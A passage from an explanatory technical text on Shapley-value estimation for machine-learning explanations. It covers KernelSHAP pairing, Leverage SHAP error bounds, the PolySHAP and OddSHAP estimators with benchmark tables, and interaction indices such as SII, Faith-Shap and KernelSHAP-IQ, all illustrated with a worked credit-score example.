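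Real models usually have higher-order interactions. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove a theorem that applies to any game. It compares KernelSHAP with a larger regression that fits a coefficient for every pair of features as well as every single feature, then splits each pair's coefficient equally between its two members. If both regressions use the same paired sample and have unique solutions, they give exactly the same Shapley estimates. With 20 features, the larger regression has 210 coefficients, while paired KernelSHAP needs only 20 and can also run on samples too small for the larger regression.

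To see why, let xᵢ be +1 if feature i is present and −1 if absent. The pair term, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, equals (1 + xᵢ + xⱼ + xᵢxⱼ)/4. The linear fit already includes the constant and the individual xᵢ, so the pair term adds only the product xᵢxⱼ. Taking the complement of S flips the signs of both xᵢ and xⱼ, so their product has the same value on S and on its complement.

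Any fitting error can be split in the same way, into a part o that reverses sign on the complement and a part e that doesn't. The squared errors for a pair of complements then add up to

(e + o)² + (e − o)² = 2e² + 2o².

The cross terms cancel, so the regression fits the two parts separately. Only the part that reverses sign affects the Shapley values, and adding pairwise terms leaves it unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) uses this separation to extend the theorem. With paired samples, adding fourth-order terms to a regression with terms up to order three doesn't change the Shapley estimates, and the same holds for every odd order and the next even one. An estimator therefore has to model interactions of at least three features to improve on paired KernelSHAP, and 20 features have 1,140 groups of three.

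Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 of the SHAP library applies pairing inconsistently, leaving coalitions of exactly half the features unpaired when n is even. They could not tell whether this was intentional. In their ten-feature tests, pairing these coalitions too made the estimates clearly more accurate.

### When pairing makes estimates worse

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples. But they compare m pairs with m single draws, and each pair takes two evaluations. Compared with 2m single draws, which take the same number of evaluations, pairing can increase the variance.

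Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give an exact condition for estimators that average the sampled values with fixed coefficients, such as the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. For the same number of evaluations, pairing lowers the expected squared error if and only if

K × E[v(S) × v(N without S)] + Σ (φᵢ − [v(N) − v(empty coalition)]/n)² > 0,

where K is a positive constant that depends on n and the sampling probabilities, and E is an average over coalitions. The second term is never negative, so pairing always helps if all coalition values have the same sign. It can hurt if a coalition and its complement tend to have values of opposite sign.

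In the credit score example, all coalition values are zero or positive. With four evaluations, pairing reduces the expected squared error of the unbiased version from 605 to 319. Subtracting 20 points from every value, including the empty coalition's, leaves the Shapley values and the paired error unchanged but lowers the unpaired error to 185. This shift alone makes pairing less accurate than not pairing.

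This corrects a claim in Covert and Lee's appendix that, for the unbiased version, pairing lowers the variance of every Shapley estimate in any game. Their inequality holds for the entries of b̂, but not for the attributions computed from them. Adalina is an averaging estimator that subtracts a running mean from the values, which removes the dependence on the zero point. The condition for Adalina therefore uses the covariance between complements instead of the average product. Li, Yu and Low also show that simply adding complements to Adalina's sample cancels the benefit of subtracting the mean.

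The condition does not apply to the original KernelSHAP, which measures every value from v(empty coalition), so adding a constant to all the values doesn't change its estimates. But pairing can still make its estimates less accurate, because a complement's value may add no information. Suppose a model adds 48 points when at least two of three features are present and nothing otherwise, so that each feature has a Shapley value of 16. The values of a coalition and its complement always add up to 48, so either one determines the other. Two pairs give estimates such as 0, 0 and 48, with a squared error of 1,536, while four coalitions that don't form two pairs give 19.2, 19.2 and 9.6 in some order, with a squared error of about 61.

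Pairing helps when a coalition and its complement share much of the variation in v, as they do when pairwise interactions are strong. Covert and Lee's results on four data sets suggest that this is common in practice. To check a particular model, a user can run KernelSHAP with and without pairing on the same budget and compare the error bars.

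## How accurate is KernelSHAP, and what is proved about it?

KernelSHAP's reputation for accuracy began with one figure in the paper that introduced it. Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They ran each method 200 times at each sample size to estimate the attribution of one feature for one input to each tree, and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates. They concluded that KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than the sampling method to reach the same accuracy, and that LIME's values can differ considerably from the Shapley values.

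Two features in two trees are weak evidence. The KernelSHAP in the figure also used a debiased lasso instead of plain weighted least squares. A lasso penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and debiasing corrects the shrinkage of the rest. The theorem about the Shapley kernel in the same paper requires a fit without a penalty. A penalty helps most with a tree that ignores 97 of its 100 features, and Lundberg and Lee report that the gain was largest with regularisation. The competing method was also fairly weak. It drew separate random orders for each feature, although a single order yields a contribution for every feature.

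Hugh Chen and colleagues (2022) later made the comparison more systematic in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, which sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove a feature and how they make the calculation feasible. Accuracy tests usually take the value function as given, so they cover only the second choice. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, introduced a frequently tested alternative called SVARM. It estimates the average value of coalitions with a feature and subtracts the estimated average value of coalitions without it. For income in the credit score, these averages are 28 and 10 points, which gives 18. One version also separates coalitions by size and computes the averages for the smallest and largest sizes exactly. The estimates are unbiased and every sampled coalition is used for every feature,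 but the two averages come from different coalitions, so variation due to the other features doesn't cancel. Musco and Witter note that splitting the sum in this way tends to perform poorly because each half has high variance.

### Where the true values come from

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values. With up to about 16 features, researchers can compute them by evaluating every coalition (65,536 for 16 features). With more features, they mostly use TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and sums of trees.

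The baseline game shows why this is possible. A tree asks a series of questions about a case until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number c. Take one leaf. Suppose that a of the features satisfy the questions on its path only with the applicant's values, that b features satisfy them only with the reference values, and that the rest satisfy them either way. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains all of the first group and none of the second. Each feature in the first group therefore gets

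c × (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)!,

where the fraction is the probability that a random order puts the rest of its group before it and the whole second group after it. Each feature in the second group gets −c × a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)! by the same reasoning. If a leaf holds 12 points and requires the applicant's income and repayment history, each of the two gets 6. Additivity then allows us to sum over leaves and trees, so the work depends on the number of leaves and not on the number of coalitions.

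Tree benchmarks measure an estimator's error against the Shapley values of one fixed game. If that game averages over 50 reference rows, as in some of the tests discussed here, the error does not include the effect of choosing those rows. Trees also have simpler interactions than many other models. If no path involves more than four features, the game has no interactions among five or more, however many trees the model adds up. Musco and Witter tested boosted models with 100 trees of this kind. An estimator that does well on such models may do worse on a neural network.

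### Leverage scores

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression. Musco and Witter consider this choice heuristic, and their estimator, Leverage SHAP, draws them in proportion to their leverage scores instead. The leverage score of row x in a regression with matrix X is

x(XᵀX)⁺xᵀ,

where ⁺ denotes the inverse, or a substitute for it when no ordinary inverse exists. A score of 1 means that the row alone determines some combination of the coefficients. A score near 0 means that other rows contain almost the same information.

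In the Shapley regression the scores are very simple. Since the attributions must add up to a fixed total, only changes that sum to zero are possible. We can therefore subtract each row's average from its entries, which leaves 1 − s/n for the features in a coalition of size s and −s/n for the others. The squares of these entries add up to s(n − s)/n. With the weights w(s) = 1/(n−2 choose s−1), any change that sums to zero raises the minimum error by n − 1 times its squared length, so XᵀX acts on such changes as multiplication by n − 1. The leverage score is therefore

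w(s) × s(n − s)/[n(n − 1)] = 1/(n choose s).

There are (n choose s) coalitions of size s, so their leverage scores add up to 1. Sampling by leverage score therefore draws every size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability. With ten features, that probability is 11.1%, whereas KernelSHAP draws size 1 about 19.6% of the time and size 5 about 7.1%. Both methods reweight the samples to correct for their sampling probabilities, so they estimate the same full regression with different amounts of noise.

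Leverage SHAP also evaluates the complement of each coalition it samples and avoids repeating coalitions. With ten features and 100 evaluations, it includes all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9, and on average about 11 coalitions of each size from 2 to 8.

### A guarantee for Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter prove that, with

m = O(n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ))

evaluations on average, Leverage SHAP has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding attributions whose weighted squared error, summed over all coalitions, is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The O hides a constant factor. With 20 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 4,100, compared with more than a million coalitions. It grows only slightly faster than n, whereas each new feature doubles the number of coalitions.

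The theorem bounds how well the attributions fit the game. It therefore also bounds how far they are from the Shapley values, which is what users want to know, because the excess error is n − 1 times the sum of squared differences between the estimates and the Shapley values. For the credit score, the minimum error is 348, so ε = 0.1 allows an excess of 34.8, and the squared differences add up to at most 17.4. The estimates have the same total as the Shapley values, so their errors sum to zero and no single attribution can be off by more than about 3.4 points.

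Musco and Witter write the general result as

Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε × γ × Σφᵢ²,

where γ is the minimum error divided by the amount by which the Shapley values fit better than an equal split. For the credit score, γ is 348/688, or about 0.51. The guarantee is weak when γ is large, which happens when interactions are strong or the attributions are nearly equal. In the earlier model that adds 48 points when at least two of three features are present, an equal split is already the best fit, and the minimum error is 1,536. With ε = 0.1, the estimate for one feature could still be off by about 7.2 points, although its Shapley value is only 16.

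In tests on four data sets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40. Musco and Witter constructed games with different values of γ and found that the error of every estimator they tried rose with γ, so the dependence on γ isn't just a product of the proof.

For models like the credit score, however, the bound is far too loose. Leverage SHAP samples in pairs, so it effectively fits the targets [v(S) + v(N) − v(N without S)]/2 instead of v(S). The theorem holds for any game, so it also applies to the one formed by these targets, which has the same Shapley values. In the credit score, each target differs from the corresponding sum of Shapley values by only 1 point, so the minimum error is 6 instead of 348. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the squared differences falls from 17.4 to 0.3. In the two-out-of-three model, the targets equal the original values, so the bound stays the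 same.

No practical method can guarantee that each attribution is within, for example, a factor of two of its true value. Musco and Witter consider a game that is zero for all coalitions, except possibly one. If there is no exception, every Shapley value is zero. If there is one, some Shapley values are nonzero, and finding the exception can require checking every coalition. A bound on the total error therefore gives little information about a feature with a small attribution.

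### Halving the error

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight data sets from the SHAP library, using boosted trees and TreeSHAP. They measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared Shapley values, and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows the average error for four of the data sets at ten evaluations per feature.

| Estimator | Diabetes (10 features) | Census income (12) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) |
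|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without pairs | 5.9% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| KernelSHAP with pairs | 0.38% | 0.64% | 0.77% | 2.6% |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.79% | 1.04% | 0.71% | 2.3% |
| Permutation sampling in the SHAP library | 0.85% | 1.32% | 0.57% | 2.9% |
| Leverage SHAP without pairs | 3.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Leverage SHAP with pairs, repeats allowed | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 1.4% |
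| Leverage SHAP | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.51% | 1.4% |

A squared error of 1% corresponds to a typical error of 10%. For the credit score, that would be about 3.3 points in total. An error of this size is small enough to rank repayment history above income, but it is larger than the 2 points attributed to length of employment. So with ten evaluations per feature, the library's KernelSHAP estimates large attributions fairly well, but the small ones are uncertain.

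Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the library's KernelSHAP across all data sets and budgets between 5 and 160 evaluations per feature, excluding cases where the budget covered every coalition. The ratio of Leverage SHAP's error to KernelSHAP's ranged from 0.05 to 0.75. On the four data sets with 60 or more features, it was between 0.49 and 0.75.

Leverage scores account for only part of this gain. KernelSHAP with pairs and Leverage SHAP with repeats differ mainly in how often they draw each coalition size, and switching from the first to the second reduces the error by 4% on the diabetes data and 47% on the crime data. Pairing matters more, since it reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting. The library's version was less accurate than the simpler paired KernelSHAP on the diabetes and census data, possibly because of the inconsistent pairing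 that Olsen and Jullum found in the library. Some of the 50% reduction may therefore come from flaws in the library's code.

The same tests weaken the conclusion from 2017. The library's permutation method uses each order of the features to estimate every feature's value, then does the same with the order reversed. On seven of the data sets, ten evaluations per feature did not cover every coalition. KernelSHAP's average error was smaller than the permutation method's on five of these, but only by 2% to 21%. It was 25% larger on the health survey and 2.3 times as large on a housing data set. Leverage SHAP had a smaller average error than the permutation method on all seven.

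The proof assumes that the number of sampled coalitions of each size is random, but the released code, which was used in the tests, fixes this number in advance. Musco and Witter also tested a version with random counts and found similar accuracy, so the difference probably matters little in practice.

### Guarantees for KernelSHAP itself

Until 2025, the theory for KernelSHAP's own sampling described only its behaviour as the sample grows very large. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first guarantees for a finite number of evaluations. They write the attributions as an equal split plus changes that sum to zero. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary regression and avoids the formula that had hindered Covert and Lee's analysis.

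For KernelSHAP, the number of evaluations they require has the form

m = O(G/(δε²) + n log n × log(n/δ)).

With this many evaluations, the square root of the summed squared errors is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is in points, whereas in Musco and Witter's theorem it is a proportion. The first term controls the noise from the part of the game that a linear fit can't explain. G measures the size of that part and is zero when there are no interactions. The second term makes the sampled regression matrix close enough to the full one for a stable solution.

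This also helps explain why the unbiased version of KernelSHAP did so much worse in Covert and Lee's experiments. Its guarantee depends on the size of the coalition values as well as the errors of the best fit. For the credit score, the squared values of the six intermediate coalitions add up to 2,764, while the squared errors of the best fit add up to 348. Subtracting an equal split first reduces the 2,764 to 1,036, and Chen and colleagues found that this correction improves the unbiased version in practice.

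In the worst case, the bound for KernelSHAP is larger than the one for leverage scores by a factor of about log n, because KernelSHAP rarely draws medium-sized coalitions. With ten features, leverage sampling draws coalitions of half the features 1.6 times as often as KernelSHAP does. With 100 features the ratio is 2.6, and with 1,000 it is 3.7. But if a linear fit fails mainly on the smallest and largest coalitions, KernelSHAP draws more of its samples where the fit is poor, and its bound can be smaller by a factor of up to n/log n.

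Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise that draws coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√[s(n − s)]. Apart from constants, its bound is never worse than the one for leverage scores and can be better by a factor of √n. Li and colleagues later proved that, for the unbiased version, only this distribution minimises their bound on the number of evaluations when the coalition values are bounded.

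The choice of distribution makes less difference in practice. On eight tabular data sets with boosted trees, the three distributions performed comparably. Leverage scores did slightly better than the compromise and more clearly better than KernelSHAP's weights. The library's KernelSHAP was generally less accurate than the new framework's regression estimators but more accurate than the averaging ones.

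The guarantees are of little direct use in deciding when to stop sampling. G depends on the values of all coalitions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so a user can't compute the bound. The theorem also covers single draws, whereas the experiments and the software use pairs. Error bars from the sample are less rigorous, but a user can compute them.

### Estimators that model interactions

The most accurate recent estimators approximate the game with a more flexible function than a linear one, then compute that function's Shapley values. PolySHAP adds coefficients for groups of features to the regression and divides each coefficient equally among the group's members. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the regression returns the exact Shapley values once the sample contains every coalition, however the groups are chosen.

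PolySHAP was tested on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, with 30 predictions explained in each game and at most 20,000 evaluations. Adding pairs of features improved accuracy when samples were unpaired, but groups of three were necessary when samples were paired, as the theorem on pairing implies. PolySHAP with groups of three was the most accurate method on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. With 60 features there are 34,220 groups of three, which exceeds the limit of 20,000 evaluations, so PolySHAP could include only a few of them and its accuracy improved less.

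RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values as a proxy model. It computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, then adds an estimate of the Shapley values of the residuals. Without this correction, the estimate could stay wrong however many coalitions were sampled. RegressionMSR was the only other method that performed about as well as PolySHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that it had an advantage, since all the tabular models in the test were made of trees.

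OddSHAP combines the two ideas. It works as follows.

1. Sample coalitions together with their complements.
2. Fit boosted trees to the coalition values and use them to find the most important groups with an odd number of features. Groups with an even number can be left out, because the part of the game they describe doesn't affect the Shapley values.
3. Fit the Shapley-kernel regression with all single features and these groups, using about one coefficient for every ten evaluations.
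4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

The trees only select the groups, so the final regression can correct their mistakes. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values, so any mistakes remain.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on eight games. The table shows mean squared errors at roughly 100 evaluations per feature, divided by Leverage SHAP's error, so a value below 1 means a lower error than Leverage SHAP's.

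| Game | Features | Permutation sampling | SVARM | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, language model | 14 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| House prices | 15 | 16 | 97 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Photographs, image model | 16 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 109 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, independent features | 60 | 5.0 | 85 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic, correlated features | 60 | 5.6 | 39 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
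| Health survey | 79 | 5.6 | 65 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | 3.6 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP was more accurate than Leverage SHAP on every game. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, its error was 6 to 62 times smaller, with the largest gain on the cancer data. This range excludes the house-price game, where the improvement was so large that the researchers treated it as an outlier. For the film reviews, however, 10,000 evaluations cover about 61% of the 16,384 coalitions, which is more than most users would run. At 1,440 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was only 1.7 times smaller.

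In six of the eight games, the model being explained is a boosted-tree model. OddSHAP and RegressionMSR also use boosted trees to find patterns in the coalition values, which probably helps them but can't fully explain their results. RegressionMSR did worse than Leverage SHAP on two of the tree games, and it did better than both Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP on the language and image models.

Tree benchmarks can be misleading. Another method in the same tests, FFD-RD, uses a fixed set of coalitions and assumes no interactions among five or more features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree games for the same number of evaluations, but on the two neural networks its errors were about 35 and 41 times as large as OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to high-order interactions, which were largely negligible in the trees but still strong in the networks.

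Better estimators also take longer to run. OddSHAP's regression takes time proportional to the cube of the budget, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups when the budget is large. The extra time hardly matters if computing each coalition value means running a slow model, but if the model is a small tree, it may be faster to evaluate more coalitions with a simpler estimator.

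### Accurate estimates of what?

All these errors are distances from the Shapley values of a given game, and Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies even to exact values.

Some tests try to measure usefulness separately. In an insertion test, researchers add features in the order of their attributions and record how quickly the model's output recovers. Chen and colleagues ran this test on images with 500 and with 100,000 samples. All estimators had insertion scores within a few percentage points of each other on handwritten digits, where they used 64 features, but the scores differed by more than 20 points on small colour photographs with 3,072 features. Accuracy therefore mattered much more when there were many features to rank. An insertion test uses only the order of the attributions, however, and it runs the model on the same kind of artificial inputs as the game.

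The choice of game can matter far more than estimation error. In the example with a feature and its exact copy, the marginal game gives attributions of 0.5 and 0, and the conditional game gives 0.25 and 0.25. If someone wants the conditional values but computes the marginal ones exactly, the relative squared error is 100%. By comparison, the library's KernelSHAP had an average error of 2.3% on the crime data with only ten evaluations per feature.

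## How can the regression be extended to interactions between features?

Even exact Shapley values give only one number per feature, which can hide how features work together. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues show this with a small neural network that predicts California house prices from eight features. For one house, the longitude of −122.44 and the latitude of 37.8 both have positive Shapley values, as if being far west and far north each raised the price. When pairs of features also get values, latitude's own contribution almost disappears, and most of it moves to the pair of latitude and longitude. The house is in San Francisco, and the model responds to that location.

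The result is less surprising on a map. Together, the latitude of 37.8 and the longitude of −122.44 are in an expensive city, but this experiment replaces absent features with their average values. With the average longitude in the data, about −119.6, the same latitude is in Yosemite National Park. With the average latitude, about 35.6, the same longitude is in the Pacific Ocean.

Words can also change each other's effect. In a film review that a language model rates as positive, "forget" alone counts towards a negative rating, but "never" and "forget" together contribute strongly to the positive rating. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) found the same pattern in a review containing "Never forgot", using a model that outputs a probability. Each word had a negative attribution, but the pair's was +0.818. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each had a positive attribution,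 but the pair's was −0.375.

Shapley values hide interaction effects because they divide each Möbius coefficient equally among its features. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) plotted the Shapley value of age against age for a classifier that predicts income. The points were scattered because people of the same age got different attributions depending on their other features. As they gave larger groups of features their own attributions, the scatter shrank until the attribution for age depended only on a person's age.

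### Averaging a joint effect

The marginal contribution has a natural counterpart for two features. Take a coalition T that contains neither i nor j, and compare what the two add together with what each adds separately:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is the discrete derivative of the pair. For income and repayment history, it is 42 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 12 when length of employment is absent, and 48 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 18 when it is present. For a larger group S, the discrete derivative is the sum of the values of T ∪ L over every subset L of S, each multiplied by (−1)^(|S| − |L|).

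The Shapley interaction index (SII), which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the discrete derivative over all coalitions of the other features:

SII(S) = Σ [|T|!(n − |T| − |S|)!/(n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S(T).

As in the Shapley value, each size of T has the same total weight. For a single feature, the formula is the Shapley value. For the credit score, income and repayment history have an SII of (12 + 18)/2 = 15. The other two pairs have a discrete derivative of 0 without the third feature and 6 with it, so each has an SII of 3.

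We can also compute SII from the Möbius coefficients. The SII of a group S is the sum of m(R)/(|R| − |S| + 1) over every group R that contains S, including S itself. For income and repayment history, this gives 12 + 6/2 = 15. The two pairs that include length of employment have Möbius coefficients of zero, so their 3 points each come entirely from the joint effect of 6 among all three features.

SII is the only index that is additive and symmetric, gives zero to groups with a null feature, matches the Shapley value for single features and follows a recursive rule. For pairs, the rule is to merge the two features into one, take the Shapley value of the merged feature, and subtract the Shapley value that each feature would have if the other did not exist. Income and repayment history merged into one feature have a Shapley value of (42 + 48)/2 = 45. Income has a Shapley value of 10 without repayment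 history, and repayment history has one of 20 without income, so the SII of the pair is 45 − 10 − 20 = 15. The rule has a clear meaning for pairs, since it compares having both features together with having each one separately. Tsai and colleagues consider this axiom less natural than Shapley's and argue that it only serves to make the index unique.

A positive SII usually means that two features complement each other. A negative one is often read as redundancy, but can also mean that one feature suppresses the other's effect. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares "1 OR 1" with "1 AND 0". If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both have an interaction of −1/4. In "1 OR 1", either input makes the other unnecessary, whereas in "1 AND 0", the second input switches off the effect of the first. The single-feature attributions help separate the cases,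 because the second input raises the output in "1 OR 1" and lowers it in "1 AND 0". In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished the two kinds of effect, but a set of rules that also used the attribution of the remaining features usually did.

### Making the numbers add up

The Shapley values of the credit score already add up to 48. Adding the SII values of the three pairs brings the total to 48 + 15 + 3 + 3 = 69, so SII counts some points more than once. Tsai and colleagues cite more extreme games, in which v(N) is 1 but the sum of all SII values grows without limit as the number of features increases.

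k-SII corrects the double counting for groups of up to k features. Lundberg and colleagues used the version for pairs in 2020, and Bordt and von Luxburg extended it to larger groups under the name n-Shapley values. With k = 2, each pair keeps its SII, and each of its two members gives up half of that amount:

Φᵢ = φᵢ − ½ Σ SII(ij), over all other features j.

Income gets 18 − (15 + 3)/2 = 9, repayment history gets 28 − (15 + 3)/2 = 19, and length of employment gets 2 − (3 + 3)/2 = −1. These values and those of the pairs add up to 9 + 19 − 1 + 15 + 3 + 3 = 48.

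Length of employment never lowers the score in any coalition, even though its own term is −1. That term is negative because its two pair terms attribute more to it than it adds when only one other feature is present. Splitting each pair's number equally between its members restores the Shapley value, −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2. A single-feature term in 2-SII is therefore not the feature's effect on its own, which is 0 here. The same caution applies to latitude in the house-price example.

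For larger k, the correction uses the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. Going from k − 1 to k adds a term to the value of each smaller group S. This term is the sum of the SII values of all groups of size k that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index k − |S|. For the credit score with k = 3, the pair of income and repayment history gets 15 − 6/2 = 12, and income alone gets 9 + 6/6 = 10. These values are the Möbius coefficients, which k-SII always equals when k is the number of features.

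A larger k describes the model more completely but soon gives too many numbers to read. With 20 features there are 210 terms for k = 2, 1,350 for k = 3 and 6,195 for k = 4. Larger groups also need more accurate coalition values. A discrete derivative for s features combines 2ˢ values, so with independent errors of equal size its variance is 2ˢ times that of one value. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on a single interaction, using up to a million samples to estimate the value function. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, the estimates also showed smaller interactions that the function did not have.

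### Adding groups to the KernelSHAP regression

Faith-Shap takes a more direct route. Tsai and colleagues keep the Shapley-kernel regression and give every group of up to k features its own coefficient. A group's coefficient counts towards a coalition's fitted value if the coalition contains the whole group. They minimise

Σ π(|S|) × [v(S) − Σ φ_T]²,

where the inner sum runs over the groups T inside S with at most k members, including the empty group. The fit has to match v(empty coalition) and v(N) exactly, as in KernelSHAP. With k = 1, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

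Tsai and colleagues prove that, for a regression of this form, only the Shapley kernel gives an index that satisfies all four Shapley axioms extended to groups. Without the best-fit requirement, many indices satisfy the four axioms, including 2-SII and the earlier Shapley–Taylor index. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every group below the maximum size its Möbius coefficient and divides the larger interactions among the groups of maximum size. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023) called the search for a unique index an open question and counted three definitions that differ in their axioms.

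These are the values for the credit score:

| Group | Möbius coefficient | SII | 2-SII | Faith-Shap, k = 2 | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (A) | 10 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Repayment history (B) | 20 | 28 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Length of employment (C) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A and B | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| A and C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
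| A, B and C | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Total | 48 | 75 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

With 2-SII or Faith-Shap, the fitted value is off by 1 point for every coalition except the empty and full ones. The squared errors add up to 6, compared with 348 for the Shapley values alone. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features but off by 2 points for every pair, so its squared errors add up to 12.

### Where SII and Faith-Shap differ

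2-SII and Faith-Shap agree here because there are only three features. With four, they can differ. Suppose a model adds 60 points if all four of its features are present and nothing otherwise. SII gives each pair a third of the 60 points, and Faith-Shap gives it 0.30 of them:

| | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SII | −15 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −12 | 18 | 60 |

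The difference comes from how the two indices average the discrete derivative. For a pair, SII gives every size of the surrounding coalition T the same weight. For the largest groups in Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues' formula gives size t a weight proportional to (t + 1)(n − 1 − t), which favours medium sizes. With four features, the Faith-Shap weights for sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The 60 points appear only when both other features are present, so Faith-Shap gives a pair 0.3 of them. With three features, the weights are equal and the indices agree. The gap widens for larger interactions, and a pair gets about 0.11 of a ten-way coefficient from SII but about 0.055 from Faith-Shap.

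Tsai and colleagues argue for their index, Faith-Shap, with a made-up team of 11 people. A team of two or more produces one unit per person minus 0.1 for every pair of members, and a person working alone produces nothing. They expect an interaction close to −0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, SII gives 0 and Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1. The exception for people working alone shifts SII by 0.1, because SII gives the smallest surrounding coalitions as much weight as any other size. The exception barely affects Faith-Shap. This is useful if one wants to know how most teams behave, but an index that reflects the exception is not wrong, since the exception is part of the game.

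None of the three indices has every desirable property. SII satisfies the recursive rule, and a pair's value stays the same whether or not the explanation also includes triples, but the values do not add up to the prediction. k-SII values do add up to the prediction and equal SII for the largest groups, but the values for smaller groups change with k. Faith-Shap values also add up to the prediction and fit the coalition values best under the Shapley kernel, but they do not satisfy the recursive rule, and all of them can change with k. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, nobody knows a formula that expresses the Faith-Shap values of smaller groups in terms of discrete derivatives.

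Faith-Shap's better fit may not matter much. In the 60-point game, the weighted squared error is 11,700 for the Shapley values, 2,100 for 2-SII and 1,980 for Faith-Shap, with weights of 1 for coalitions of one or three features and ½ for pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no interaction involves more than k features, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor all return the model's own components for single features and groups in the marginal game. In the conditional game, the features must also be independent, because dependence can create interactions that the model does not have.

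### A regression for SII

Since Faith-Shap is a regression, anyone who accepts it can extend KernelSHAP by adding columns. It was unclear for a long time how to do this for SII. Changing the weights in the Faith-Shap regression does not help. 2-SII satisfies the same four axioms as Faith-Shap but has different values, so by Tsai and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, no finite weights on the intermediate coalitions can produce it.

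Fumagalli and colleagues solved the problem in 2024 by fitting one group size at a time. Their estimator, KernelSHAP-IQ, works as follows for pairs.

1. Draw a sample of coalitions as KernelSHAP does, and compute their values.
2. Estimate the Shapley values with the usual regression.
3. Subtract the sum of the Shapley values in each sampled coalition from its value. The differences are the residuals.
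4. Fit one number per pair to the residuals. A pair's number counts with a factor of −½ if exactly one of its members is present, and not at all otherwise.
5. Subtract half of each pair's number from both members to get 2-SII.

The factor in step 4 follows from the definition of 2-SII. Each member's Shapley value includes half of the pair's interaction value, so the fit has to subtract that half when only one member is present. No correction is needed when both are present or both are absent.

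The fit in step 4 also needs new weights. A coalition of size s gets the weight

1/(n−4 choose s−2) for sizes 2 to n − 2,

and all other coalitions get a very large weight, 10⁶ in the researchers' software. With 20 features, a coalition of two has 12,870 times the weight of a coalition of ten, and the coalitions with one feature or all but one matter far more than either. The weights come from the SII formula. A coalition's value has a different factor in that formula for each pair, depending on how many members of the pair it contains, but for a given size, all these factors share a common part proportional to 1/(n−4 choose s−2).

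For the credit score, we can solve the second regression by hand. The residuals are −8 for income alone, −10 for the other two features together, −8 and −10 for repayment history and its complement, and −2 and −4 for length of employment and its complement. A coalition and its complement separate the same pairs, so they have the same fitted value, and the best the regression can do is to match their average. This gives three equations:

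- −½ × [SII(AB) + SII(AC)] = −9
- −½ × [SII(AB) + SII(BC)] = −9
- −½ × [SII(AC) + SII(BC)] = −3

The solution is 15, 3 and 3. With three features, every coalition has the same very large weight, so the new weights do not affect the solution yet.

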